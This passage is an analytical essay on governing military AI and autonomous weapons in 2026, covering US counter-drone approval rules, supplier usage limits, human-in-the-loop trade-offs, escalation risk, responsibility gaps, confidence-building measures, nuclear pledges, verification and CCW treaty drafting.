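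The same memorandum exempts equipment that is not a weapon, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. This is reasonable for a microphone, but less so for a camera whose learned model determines what the gun treats as a drone. Approvers must also reuse another organisation's test results and clearances when commanders face the same threat. This avoids much duplicated work, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that a task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments. But two bases can face the same drones in very different surroundings, so a clearance from a desert range is of little use for a base beside a flying club.

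The requirement for senior approval is stricter, but the gun will probably be exempt. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though one of the under secretaries is different the second time. The directive exempts weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only objects. The programme is supposed to record why the exemption applies. If a unit later mounted the gun on a truck and used it to ambush enemy vehicles, the exemption would no longer apply and the commander would need specific approval.

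Hegseth's memorandum makes it harder to refuse a counter-drone request than to grant one. Officials who refuse must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The official announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version dated 5 November requires officials to log each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

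There is a good case for part of this, because delay can also kill people. Each approval step now also has a named owner and a deadline, which is more accountability than most bureaucracies offer. But people are more likely to approve when refusing takes extra effort, as in the experiment on correcting an AI's suggestions. The Pentagon could remove this bias by requiring one signed page of reasons whether officials approve or refuse.

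Once the gun is in place, the base commander has wide discretion. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* explains that a December 2025 policy replaced about ten older memoranda so that commanders could act against threatening drones without hesitation. Local rules still have to specify how that discretion applies to what appears on the screen. Kreps suggests standard thresholds, under which a crew could act at once on a high-confidence identification, have a person review a medium-confidence one, and gather more information on a low-confidence one. The thresholds would have to vary with local traffic, since the same score is weaker evidence where most small aircraft are harmless. Kreps also reports that NATO members apply different thresholds, so an allied crew might hold fire on a score at which an American crew would shoot.

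The armed services must certify that operators understand the gun's limits. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division could help them, but it had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council where the services share such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

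If the gun hits a light aircraft, investigators should trace responsibility back through the whole chain, asking whether the training covered light aircraft, whether the lawyers knew of any weakness, and whether the programme office retested the gun after its last update. If the inquiry only reprimands the operator and changes no contract, manual or approval, it has probably stopped too early.

### What was in force in late 2026

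| Document | Demand on people | Approval | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Three senior officials, with exemptions | In force, revision overdue |
| US AI strategy (January 2026) | Field AI quickly; remove obstacles | A board may waive requirements that no statute imposes | In force |
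| British JSP 936 (2024) | Human responsibility throughout a system's life | Senior officers for responsible AI; riskier projects go higher | In force, review due |
| China's paper to the CCW (2022) | Human control, and the ability to suspend a weapon at any time | Little published | Diplomatic position |

Directive 3000.09, which programme offices must follow, does not require a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves each attack. Pentagon statements to reporters go further but are not binding. According to NDTV, an official said this year that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Yet the targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

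The directive also leaves out software that is not a weapon, which includes most targeting aids. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revised version should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. This would extend the directive to software whose recommendations officers approve within seconds. It would also send many more programmes to the same three officials, leaving them less time for each, so the Pentagon would need a lower tier of approval for less dangerous programmes.

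The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice of such waivers, and the Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver policy among the AI provisions of the annual defence act. But the Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements and any other non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The senior review rests on a directive rather than a statute, so the board seems able to waive it too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a US Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons this summer, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

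Britain's directive is broader than the American one because it covers every defence project that includes AI. A British targeting aid therefore needs an assessment that its American equivalent might not need. Britain has also joined Additional Protocol I, so legal review is a treaty duty there. However, the ministry describes its directive as something to aim for, while the American directive names three officials who can refuse approval.

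China's 2022 paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable types. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, operate without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the category covers hardly anything an army would want, and adding an off switch would make any weapon acceptable. The air-base gun would clearly be acceptable. China has also joined Additional Protocol I, but it publishes so little about how its forces approve weapons that outsiders can compare its stated policy with American policy but cannot compare the two countries' practice.

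### The dispute with AI suppliers

Some AI companies limit what customers may do with their models, and in 2026 the Pentagon set out to end such limits in its contracts. Under its January strategy, officials must put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic refused to allow its Claude models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

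In June a White House memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into presidential policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. But the memorandum requires a repeated pattern of conduct, so a single disagreement might not be enough to end a contract.

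The government's best argument is that elected leaders and courts should decide which military acts are permissible, and that a commander cannot base plans on software that a company might switch off during a battle. The ban on unapproved changes also helps predictability, because it prevents a supplier from quietly replacing a version that testers have approved.

A supplier may limit a use of its model because it thinks the use is wrong or because it thinks the model is not reliable enough. A government can reasonably claim the right to decide whether a use is wrong, but the company's engineers may know best whether the model is reliable enough for it. Contracts that allow "any lawful use" remove both kinds of limit. They could still draw on the engineers' knowledge by requiring suppliers to disclose known failures for each proposed use, and a named official to answer in writing before going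 ahead. Without such a term, the department's own lawyers and testers have to catch problems that a supplier's refusal would once have revealed.

### Ways to limit speed and what they cost

Suppose 20 drones approach the air base together at 50 metres a second, and the radar detects them 3 kilometres away. The crew has 60 seconds before they arrive. The gun needs three seconds for each drone, assuming for simplicity that every shot hits.

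| Rule | Drones stopped | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic fire | 20 | 0 |
| Operator approves groups of up to ten, taking 10 seconds for each group | 16 | 4 |
| Operator approves each drone, taking 5 seconds | 11 | 9 |

Approving drones in groups delays fire much less than approving each one, because the operator can check the next group while the gun is still firing at the last. Even so, four drones might destroy four parked aircraft. Whether the check is worth that loss depends on how often it would stop the gun from hitting something else, such as a light aircraft flying among the drones. A commander could reasonably choose automatic fire for a short period at a remote base with closed airspace, but that choice would be hard to justify beside a civilian airport.

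Limits on area and duration have smaller drawbacks. The commander can restrict automatic fire to a zone around the runway and set the permission to expire after ten minutes unless someone renews it. Directive 3000.09 requires something similar: a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or get operator input before continuing. However, the permission may expire in the middle of an attack, and an enemy who learns the boundary can hover just outside it.

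Whether a gun is deactivated in time depends on how fast its operator reacts as well as how fast it stops. If an operator needs 12 seconds to notice that the gun is firing at the wrong targets and 5 to decide, and the gun takes 1 second to stop, it keeps firing for 18 seconds. At a rate of one target every three seconds, it would wrongly engage six targets. Slowing the gun to one target every nine seconds would cut this to two, but the gun could then stop only six of the 20 drones. Shortening the 12 seconds would be better, for example with an alarm that sounds whenever the gun aims at something broadcasting a civilian identification signal.

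A machine can also return to a safe state by itself when it loses contact or detects a fault. For the gun, this means holding fire, which protects friendly aircraft but leaves the base exposed. For a loitering munition, it may mean diving into an empty field, which destroys the munition. If jamming triggers the safe state, an enemy will jam the machine to disable it. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring two independent signs of trouble, but the machine will then react more slowly to real faults.

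Acts that cross a border need a different kind of limit, because the danger is political. If a strike requires approval from the capital and approval takes twenty minutes, a drone launch crew just inside a neighbouring country that drives away after ten will usually escape. An attacker may choose the launch site for that reason. Governments may still accept this, since the alternative is to let a base commander's software decide to strike another state.

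The same reasoning applies to any action that might affect a rival's nuclear forces. A gun crew or targeting team cannot tell during a battle which radars and command posts also serve nuclear units, so planners have to list those sites beforehand and set the software to block attacks on them until someone senior gives permission. A rival could then protect ordinary units by placing them beside listed sites, and it would have a strong reason to steal the list.

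The strongest objection to all these limits is that slowing down can lose a war. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that advantage is shifting to forces that can act coherently at computer speed. She would change the human role as conditions change. A person would approve each action where legal clarity and control of escalation matter most, supervise with the power to intervene when speed matters more, and at other times shape the goals and thresholds that the machine uses.

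This is a sensible way to run the air-base gun, where fast attacks by small drones rarely threaten to start a larger war. It helps less in the worst crises, when events move fast enough to justify letting the machine act but the risk of escalation is high enough to justify holding it back. Commanders under fire will tend to choose speed, so governments should decide in peacetime which consideration takes priority for each type of action. A force could then fire automatically at incoming drones but require a person's approval before striking the base they came from.

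### Whether a human in the loop only delays escalation

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* challenges the idea that human approval is a safeguard at all. It argues that when two sides' systems react to each other, a person on one side may not understand what is happening and will have too little time to find out. Commanders then defer to the machine. Unless something can halt the systems on every side, human involvement may only postpone escalation. People can also make escalation worse, as alarmed investors worsened the 2010 stock-market crash by selling.

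The example of Red and Blue, in which each side tries to keep slightly more drones near the border than the other, is one way to test this. With adjustments every minute, the numbers grew tenfold in about a quarter of an hour. If a Red officer must approve each increase and takes an hour to do so, the same growth takes about 16 hours. An officer who approves every request only delays the result, but 16 hours is long enough for the two governments to talk. If the officer refuses an increase, Blue moves to its programmed 5 per cent above Red and stops, so one person on one side can end the spiral, leaving Red with slightly fewer drones than Blue.

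The claim that both sides must limit speed is too strong while forces are only building up, but much more convincing once they are shooting, because a side that pauses alone lets the other fire unopposed. A rushed officer may also have neither the information nor the time to improve on the machine's decision, as with the Patriot crew in 2003. An officer whose screen offers three ways to attack and no way to wait is likely to pick an attack. Human approval limits escalation when the person can choose a milder option and has time to compare the options.

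The center proposes a battlefield version of the "circuit breakers" that stock exchanges use to suspend trading. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons. If this measure rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and AI decision aids on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks, while surveillance continued. The center recognises that an aggressor could seize its objective without triggering the breaker. It argues that a better measure could detect subtler aggression, that defenders could keep the right to respond proportionately, and that some tactical defeats are worth accepting to avoid a wider war.

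A state that expects to be invaded is unlikely to agree to such a pause. The aggressor chooses when to attack and can stop once it has what it wants, so a pause would often let it keep its gains. There would also be no equivalent of a stock exchange to enforce the halt. A narrower circuit breaker seems more realistic. A state could program its own forces to stop retaliating automatically after a set number of exchanges of fire and wait for a person to decide, while still shooting down incoming aircraft and missiles.

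### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the responsibility-gap argument in 2007. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon that learns and makes its own choices kills civilians. Its programmers could not foresee this act, and may have warned that the weapon would sometimes act unexpectedly. The commander who launched it did not control its choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. On Sparrow's argument, armies should not use the weapon if no one can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

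A common answer is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. Someone who releases a weapon without being able to anticipate its effects has acted recklessly, whatever the weapon then does, much as a driver with untested brakes is to blame for a crash even if nobody could have predicted its details. This answer handles careless use well, but it doesn't cover a commander who relied in good faith on honestly conducted tests and then encountered a rare failure.

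Another answer is that ordinary weapons leave the same gap in responsibility. When a well-maintained missile goes astray because of a hidden fault, usually no one has committed a crime. The state still has to answer for violations by its armed forces, and it can pay compensation even when no individual is guilty. But families and courts often want more than money, and a state that rarely has to blame anyone may be under less pressure to fix its machines.

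The harder cases involve many small faults. In the example of the air-base gun, the programme office might have skipped a retest, the lawyers might have accepted a thin report, and the operator might have been slow. None of these lapses alone would justify serious punishment. The best remedy is to divide the duties before an accident, so that one person answers for each version of the software, another for the limits on its use, and a third for the decision to switch on automatic mode. Each can then be blamed for failing in their own duty. Making one officer responsible for everything would be simpler, but that officer would be blamed for choices that others made years earlier.

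These answers weaken Sparrow's argument against all autonomous weapons, but it remains strong against weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, because nobody in the chain could make an informed decision to accept responsibility for them.

### Whether "responsible AI" makes objectionable weapons acceptable

Critics argue that "responsible AI" shifts the debate from whether to build a weapon to how to build it well. An official can then call a machine that finds and attacks people responsible because it has passed its tests and someone has signed the forms. Some campaigners see a similar shift in discussions of human control. The title of a side event at the September 2026 CCW meeting included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", a reference to the older demand for "meaningful human control".

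American documents give the charge some support. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon's 2022 plan presents responsible AI as a way to build trust and so speed up adoption. The January 2026 strategy then used the phrase "responsible AI" to reject suppliers' usage limits, so the phrase alone does not guarantee restraint.

Defenders, including Owen Daniels of Georgetown University in Military Times, reply that the same qualities make a system both effective and responsible, because soldiers need weapons that work as intended and whose limits they understand. This argument holds for most testing and training, but not when a restraint makes the system less effective, as with the four drones that get through while an operator checks a group.

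Written commitments give outsiders something to check. The Pentagon's 2022 plan listed 64 tasks, and without that list the GAO could not have reported that 29 of them were incomplete in April 2026. KJZZ reported that GAO auditors also found that requirements for four of the 10 projects they surveyed were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. The same weapons would probably exist without the phrase and the documents behind it, but the auditors would have had less to measure them against.

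The charge is therefore most convincing against principles that never lead anyone to refuse or change a weapon. A government that wants to rebut it can publish how many systems its reviewers rejected, restricted or sent back, and the general reasons, without naming the systems. If that number stays at zero for years while reviewers approve hundreds of projects, the critics are probably right about that government.

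## Being transparent with other states

Rival governments will also read a published count of rejected weapons. The figure may reassure them a little, or they may suspect it is fabricated. Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps that states take to reduce the chance of misreading one another, and most leave each side free to keep its weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union took an early one in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders.

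CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, applies the idea of confidence-building measures to military AI. It finds that these measures have had mixed results outside the Cold War. Agreements between India and China did not prevent border clashes in 2020, but the two armies mostly kept to a rule against firearms, which probably reduced deaths.

### What a state can disclose

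A state can choose among seven kinds of disclosure, listed here from the least to the most revealing.

| Disclosure | Benefit | What it may expose | Could a rival believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The rival learns which acts need a human order | How the force will respond to a provocation | Only partly, since secret orders may differ |
| Legal-review practice | It shows that someone can refuse a weapon | Very little, if individual reviews stay secret | Somewhat, if the figures include refusals |
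| Test standards | Fewer accidents on both sides | Methods that improve the rival's own weapons | Partly; the rival can read the standard but not watch the tests |
| Notice of exercises | Fewer alarms over unusual movements | Where and when new systems operate | Largely, because satellites and radar can check it |
| Markings or signals | Crews know what kind of craft they face | Which craft to jam, capture or provoke | Not by itself, because a false signal is cheap |
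| Incident data | It helps to tell accidents from orders | Faults that an enemy could trigger | Yes, where the rival's sensors recorded the same event |
| Inspection | First-hand evidence | Designs, weaknesses and production rates | Yes for hardware, much less for software |

Doctrine and review procedures are easy to publish, so a rival has little reason to trust them until it sees matching conduct. The United States already promotes strict legal reviews without sharing its reviews of particular weapons, and CNAS suggests doing the same with test procedures. A rival that learns to test better will have fewer accidents, but also more effective weapons. How much this matters depends on the system. Nobody gains from a rival's false nuclear alarms, so states can share methods for testing warning systems fairly freely, but a navy might prefer to keep its methods for testing ship-hunting drones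 to itself.

Notice of an exercise is easier to believe because the rival can check it. If Blue announces that 60 uncrewed boats will sail on Thursday but 200 leave port, Red will know within hours.

Markings are much weaker evidence. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, but autonomy is not visible, and the owner chooses what the paint, lights or radio signal indicate. A navy could mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous to make a deliberate ramming look like a malfunction. Even honest markings can mislead, because many craft switch between modes. CNAS notes that operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, and a foreign crew would find those systems even harder to understand.

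Language models need somewhat different measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants proposed crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models and their known weaknesses, labels showing where content came from, joint red-team and table-top exercises, and shared test data. Companies could take many of these steps without waiting for a treaty. One reason to involve companies is that AI is more an enabling technology than a weapon, a point for which the report cites Puscas's 2022 paper for UNIDIR. The CCW's talks cover weapons, so they leave out a model that drafts options for a president.

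Shoker and colleagues also argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so companies can share their safety work without giving away their performance work. This applies to a test of whether a chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making, but less well to tests of a military model, because a list of prompts that make the model recommend escalation would also help an enemy manipulate it. A company's published description of a model may also not apply to a version that a ministry has secretly modified.

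### Whether candour can invite an attack

Sceptics argue that transparency makes war more likely when it reveals a weakness. Suppose Red guards a strait with autonomous boats, and Blue will attack only if it rates its chance of success above 60 per cent. An attack has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if the boats work and a 90 per cent chance if they don't. Blue has no idea which is true, so its estimate is

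0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%,

and it stays at home. If Red now admits that the boats don't work, Blue attacks. Proving that they do work would gain Red nothing, since Blue was not going to attack anyway.

The result reverses if Blue needs only a 50 per cent chance of success to attack. Blue would then attack without knowing whether the boats work, and proof that they do would prevent a war. So the effect of disclosure depends on what Blue would do without it, which Red can only guess.

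A state might try to publish only its good results, but if it published test scores for three years and then stopped, its rivals would take the silence for bad news. This gives states a reason not to start publishing performance figures. CNAS adds that a state that holds back a weapon because it trusts a code of conduct will be vulnerable if others cheat. Democracies may face more of this risk because their bureaucracies tend to make them comply with agreements they sign.

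The sceptics are largely right about disclosing performance, but their argument is much weaker against sharing rules of conduct. If Red announces that its boats will keep 500 metres from other ships, Blue learns nothing about how well they shoot. Whether to disclose faults in a nuclear warning system is harder to judge. If Red told Blue which conditions confuse its sensors, Blue could avoid test launches at those times, which would make both safer, but Blue would also learn when Red's officers are likely to dismiss a real alarm.

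### An incidents agreement for uncrewed craft

The best-known proposal for sharing rules of conduct builds on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments signed it after their ships bumped into each other and their aircraft made threatening passes in the late 1960s. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, to use recognised signals when manoeuvring near one another, and not to simulate attacks on the other side. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and officers meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

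The agreement did not limit either fleet. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better political relations in the 1970s may explain part of the early decline. Ships still collided in the Black Sea in 1988, but the annual meetings continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to EUCOM's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, the two navies met in Moscow as late as June 2016.

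CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with rules similar to those in the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, notice of deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps a hotline. Its main attraction is that other states can see how a drone behaves even though they cannot see its code. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the 1972 agreement set general standards of conduct instead of fixed distances. The new agreement would need specific distances, because a programmer has to enter a number where a captain could interpret a phrase like "well clear".

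A hypothetical collision shows how such an agreement could work. Blue's uncrewed survey vessel has stopped in disputed water to lower a sensor. Red's uncrewed patrol boat is approaching at 15 knots, or 7.7 metres a second, when it loses its control link 500 metres away. Its software holds the last course and speed for 60 seconds in case the link returns. By then the boat has travelled 463 metres and has only 37 metres left to stop, when it needs 100.

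Under the agreement, Blue would already have given notice of the survey, and its vessel would be signalling that it could not manoeuvre. After the collision, Red's duty officer would use the hotline to say that the link had failed and that nobody had ordered a ramming. Both sides would keep other craft away. They would also need a rule on who may recover the wrecks, since each side would like to study the software in the other's vessel. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016.

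The two sides would then exchange the tracks of both craft for the previous ten minutes. If Red says its boat held a straight course but Blue's radar shows the boat turning towards the survey vessel, Red's account is false. Red may answer that Blue jammed the link. A 1989 US–Soviet agreement (United Nations, 1990) already covered harmful interference with command networks, and a new agreement could extend this to control links. At the annual meeting, Red could offer to cut the waiting time to 20 seconds without revealing any of its code. The boat would then travel 154 metres before reacting and have plenty of room to stop.

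Red might still have rammed the vessel on purpose and blamed the link. A single collision may never show whether it did, but a longer record could. Suppose a third of all close encounters happen near one disputed reef, but 11 of the 12 collisions blamed on lost links happen there. If collisions were independent and equally likely in every encounter, the chance of at least 11 of the 12 happening near the reef would be about 1 in 21,000. Red would then have to show that radio reception there is unusually bad, which Blue could check.

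The agreement remains a proposal. Horowitz suggested in 2026 that it could build on talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents, but the two countries' 1998 and 2014 agreements have not stopped dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Uncrewed craft also remove one reason for restraint, which is that a captain who rams another ship endangers his own crew.

States will also break rules that put their craft at a serious disadvantage. CNAS cites submarines in the First World War, which could not follow the old rules on stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. An underwater drone that had to broadcast its position would be similarly exposed, so an agreement is more likely to last if it begins with surface vessels and aircraft.

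If no agreement is possible, a state can announce its own rule, for example that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires on them. If every navy did the same, no ship would fire first by design, though one might still do so by mistake.

### Pledges on nuclear weapons

States have been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons, where the consequences of a malfunction are obvious to everyone. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects most of the official statements.

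| Date | Who | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning and carrying out the order |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications | Binding force, and the support of any nuclear-armed state |
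| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | What that person must be able to check |
| May 2026 | Russia | A decisive role for human judgement, with oversight by the country's leaders | Which tasks machines may perform |

The word "informing" in the 2022 wording makes a large difference because it arguably requires a person to be involved in the warning as well as the decision. The 2024 wording is satisfied even if software labels a radar track as a missile and nobody checks the label before the president sees it, since a person still makes the decision. None of the pledges gives other states a way to check it, and none restricts AI that helps conventional forces hunt missile launchers.

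In the US defence act for 2025, Congress likewise declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. However, the current version of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI omits the 2022 pledge, which the first version, in 2023, contained.

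The most ambitious text was the UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) urged nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that their command systems will not start decisions on nuclear use autonomously, and explaining how they will ensure this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

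Three of the governments that voted against the resolution had made a similar promise in 2022. They may have opposed it for the same reason the American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI. The delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

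Something similar happened in spring 2026 at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. An early draft of the final document called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that the idea had unusually broad support, including from the Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was removed from the text. The removal made no practical difference, because the conference closed on 22 May without agreeing on any document, mainly over a dispute about Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

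Sethi and Samudra conclude, on weak evidence, that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts, and both Russia and the United States restated their own policies in reports for the same conference. More likely, these governments prefer a national policy, which they can reword alone, to a shared text that others can hold them to.

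CNAS argues that a state would lose little if another cheated on such a pledge, because most states would sign only if they already planned to keep people in control. That makes the pledge easy to obtain, but it also means the pledge would change little at first. It would matter more if a government later began to fear for its missiles, because automating their launch would then mean breaking a public promise. To make the promises more concrete, Kimball proposes that AI used for early warning have no physical connection to the systems that launch missiles. He also wants the nuclear powers to report regularly to a standing group of experts. Those powers have so far held no sustained talks on how to put human control into practice.

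### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Nuclear weapons inspectors can take physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can detect autonomy this way. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network works, but experts do not yet agree on what such tracing would prove.

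Software is also easy to change. Suppose inspectors examine all 500 drones at a base on Monday and find that each one needs a human command to fire. If it takes ten minutes to load a program without that requirement, 20 technicians can convert all the drones in just over four hours. Often they would not need to load anything. Gubrud and Altmann point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that a drone which already finds and ranks its own targets may be one software switch away from full autonomy.

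Watching a drone in flight also doesn't reveal much about its autonomy, because it follows a truck and fires in the same way whether a person or a program gave the command. A drone with no detectable radio link may still be under human control through a fibre-optic cable or a very faint signal, and one that exchanges radio messages with its base may only be reporting actions its program has already selected.

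### What inspectors could check

Gubrud and Altmann think it virtually impossible to prove that software has no autonomous option, so they propose checking individual attacks afterwards. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons. Their plan adds an outside seal to the kind of log a careful force would keep for its own investigators.

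The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands given, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box", whose design everyone can examine, turns this record into a short code called a hash. The box stores the hash with the time and sends both to a second box on the weapon, which records when the weapon fires. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes at intervals, while the state keeps the records. After a suspicious strike, the organisation can ask for the record and calculate its hash again. If anyone has altered even one bit, the two hashes will not match. If the weapon fired before the command, or its box holds no hash for the attack, nobody at that console ordered it.

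This is a clever way to make a state commit to its evidence without disclosing it, but it has gaps. A state could use a weapon it never registered or refuse to hand over a record. A program could also imitate the operator's commands, though the proposed video of the operator's hands would make this harder. Each stored code comes with a time, so a thief who stole the codes would learn when and how often a force had attacked, although Gubrud and Altmann say the thief would find only gibberish. The boxes would also confirm that a human gave every command even if one person had approved 40 targets in a minute.

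Inspecting hardware works better because hardware is slower to change. Suppose a state has secretly removed the boxes from 10 of its 500 drones. If inspectors choose 50 drones at random and arrive before anyone can refit the boxes, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. Most governments would hesitate at those odds, though some might not if the penalty were only a critical report.

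States can also look for banned weapons at test sites. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that site inspections and national intelligence should reveal any banned programme large enough to threaten another state's security. This is plausible for a swarm of large aircraft, which needs many visible flights, but less plausible for small drones, whose developers can do much of the work in simulators and the rest in a hangar or an ongoing war.

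States can also limit features that anyone can observe, such as a craft's size, range, number or location. For instance, they could agree to keep uncrewed vessels out of a strip of sea and check this by radar. But clashes are usually most likely in places that both sides claim, and CNAS warns that a government may see staying away as weakening its claim. CNAS expects such limits to work best where both sides already recognise that an area is in dispute.

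It is also easy to check whether a vehicle is designed for a crew, because one built without a crew has no cockpit or cabin. Gubrud and Altmann therefore say that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be straightforward to verify. But it would outlaw remotely piloted drones that many armed forces already use, so few states would accept it. They are more likely to accept a narrower ban. CNAS suggests that nuclear powers forgo nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines, bombers and fighters that can return to base. No state was known to have deployed any of these in 2021. Missiles would remain legal because they fly only one way. Russia would probably argue that its nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon, is exempt for the same reason, so negotiators would have to decide whether to name it in the text.

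## Writing the principles into international rules

Whether a treaty covers a weapon like Poseidon can depend on one word in a definition. Governments in the CCW have been drafting a text on autonomous weapons since 2024, and their arguments show how hard it is to turn a principle such as predictability into a rule. The expert group had to agree by consensus on elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. He told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on the text over three years.

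The UN's transcripts of these meetings are machine-generated and unofficial, but they are good enough to track the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" across the drafts.

### Four words in nine months

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, named none of the four principles but included some of their substance. It prohibited using a weapon whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also said that states should make sure people understand what a weapon can and cannot do, and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) reported cautious optimism and remaining concerns when the Chair discussed this version with observers in January.

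By July, paragraph 39(c) of the draft report contained all four words. Stop Killer Robots later welcomed them as "reinstated", so earlier versions had presumably included them.

| Version | Paragraph | The four words |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | None | None |
| 7 July 2026 | 39(c) | All four, with "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" |
| Chair's August suggestions | 40(c) | All four, without "adequately" |
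| 3 September 2026 | 39(c) | "Explainable" gone, the other three kept |
| Adopted report, 4 September 2026 | None | None, according to Human Rights Watch |

The Chair had removed "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous. He also added wording that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, should be predictable. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye objected on 2 September that learning systems cannot be absolutely predictable. It said the new wording could be read literally as demanding a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. Australia, France, Singapore and Japan also wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" put back.

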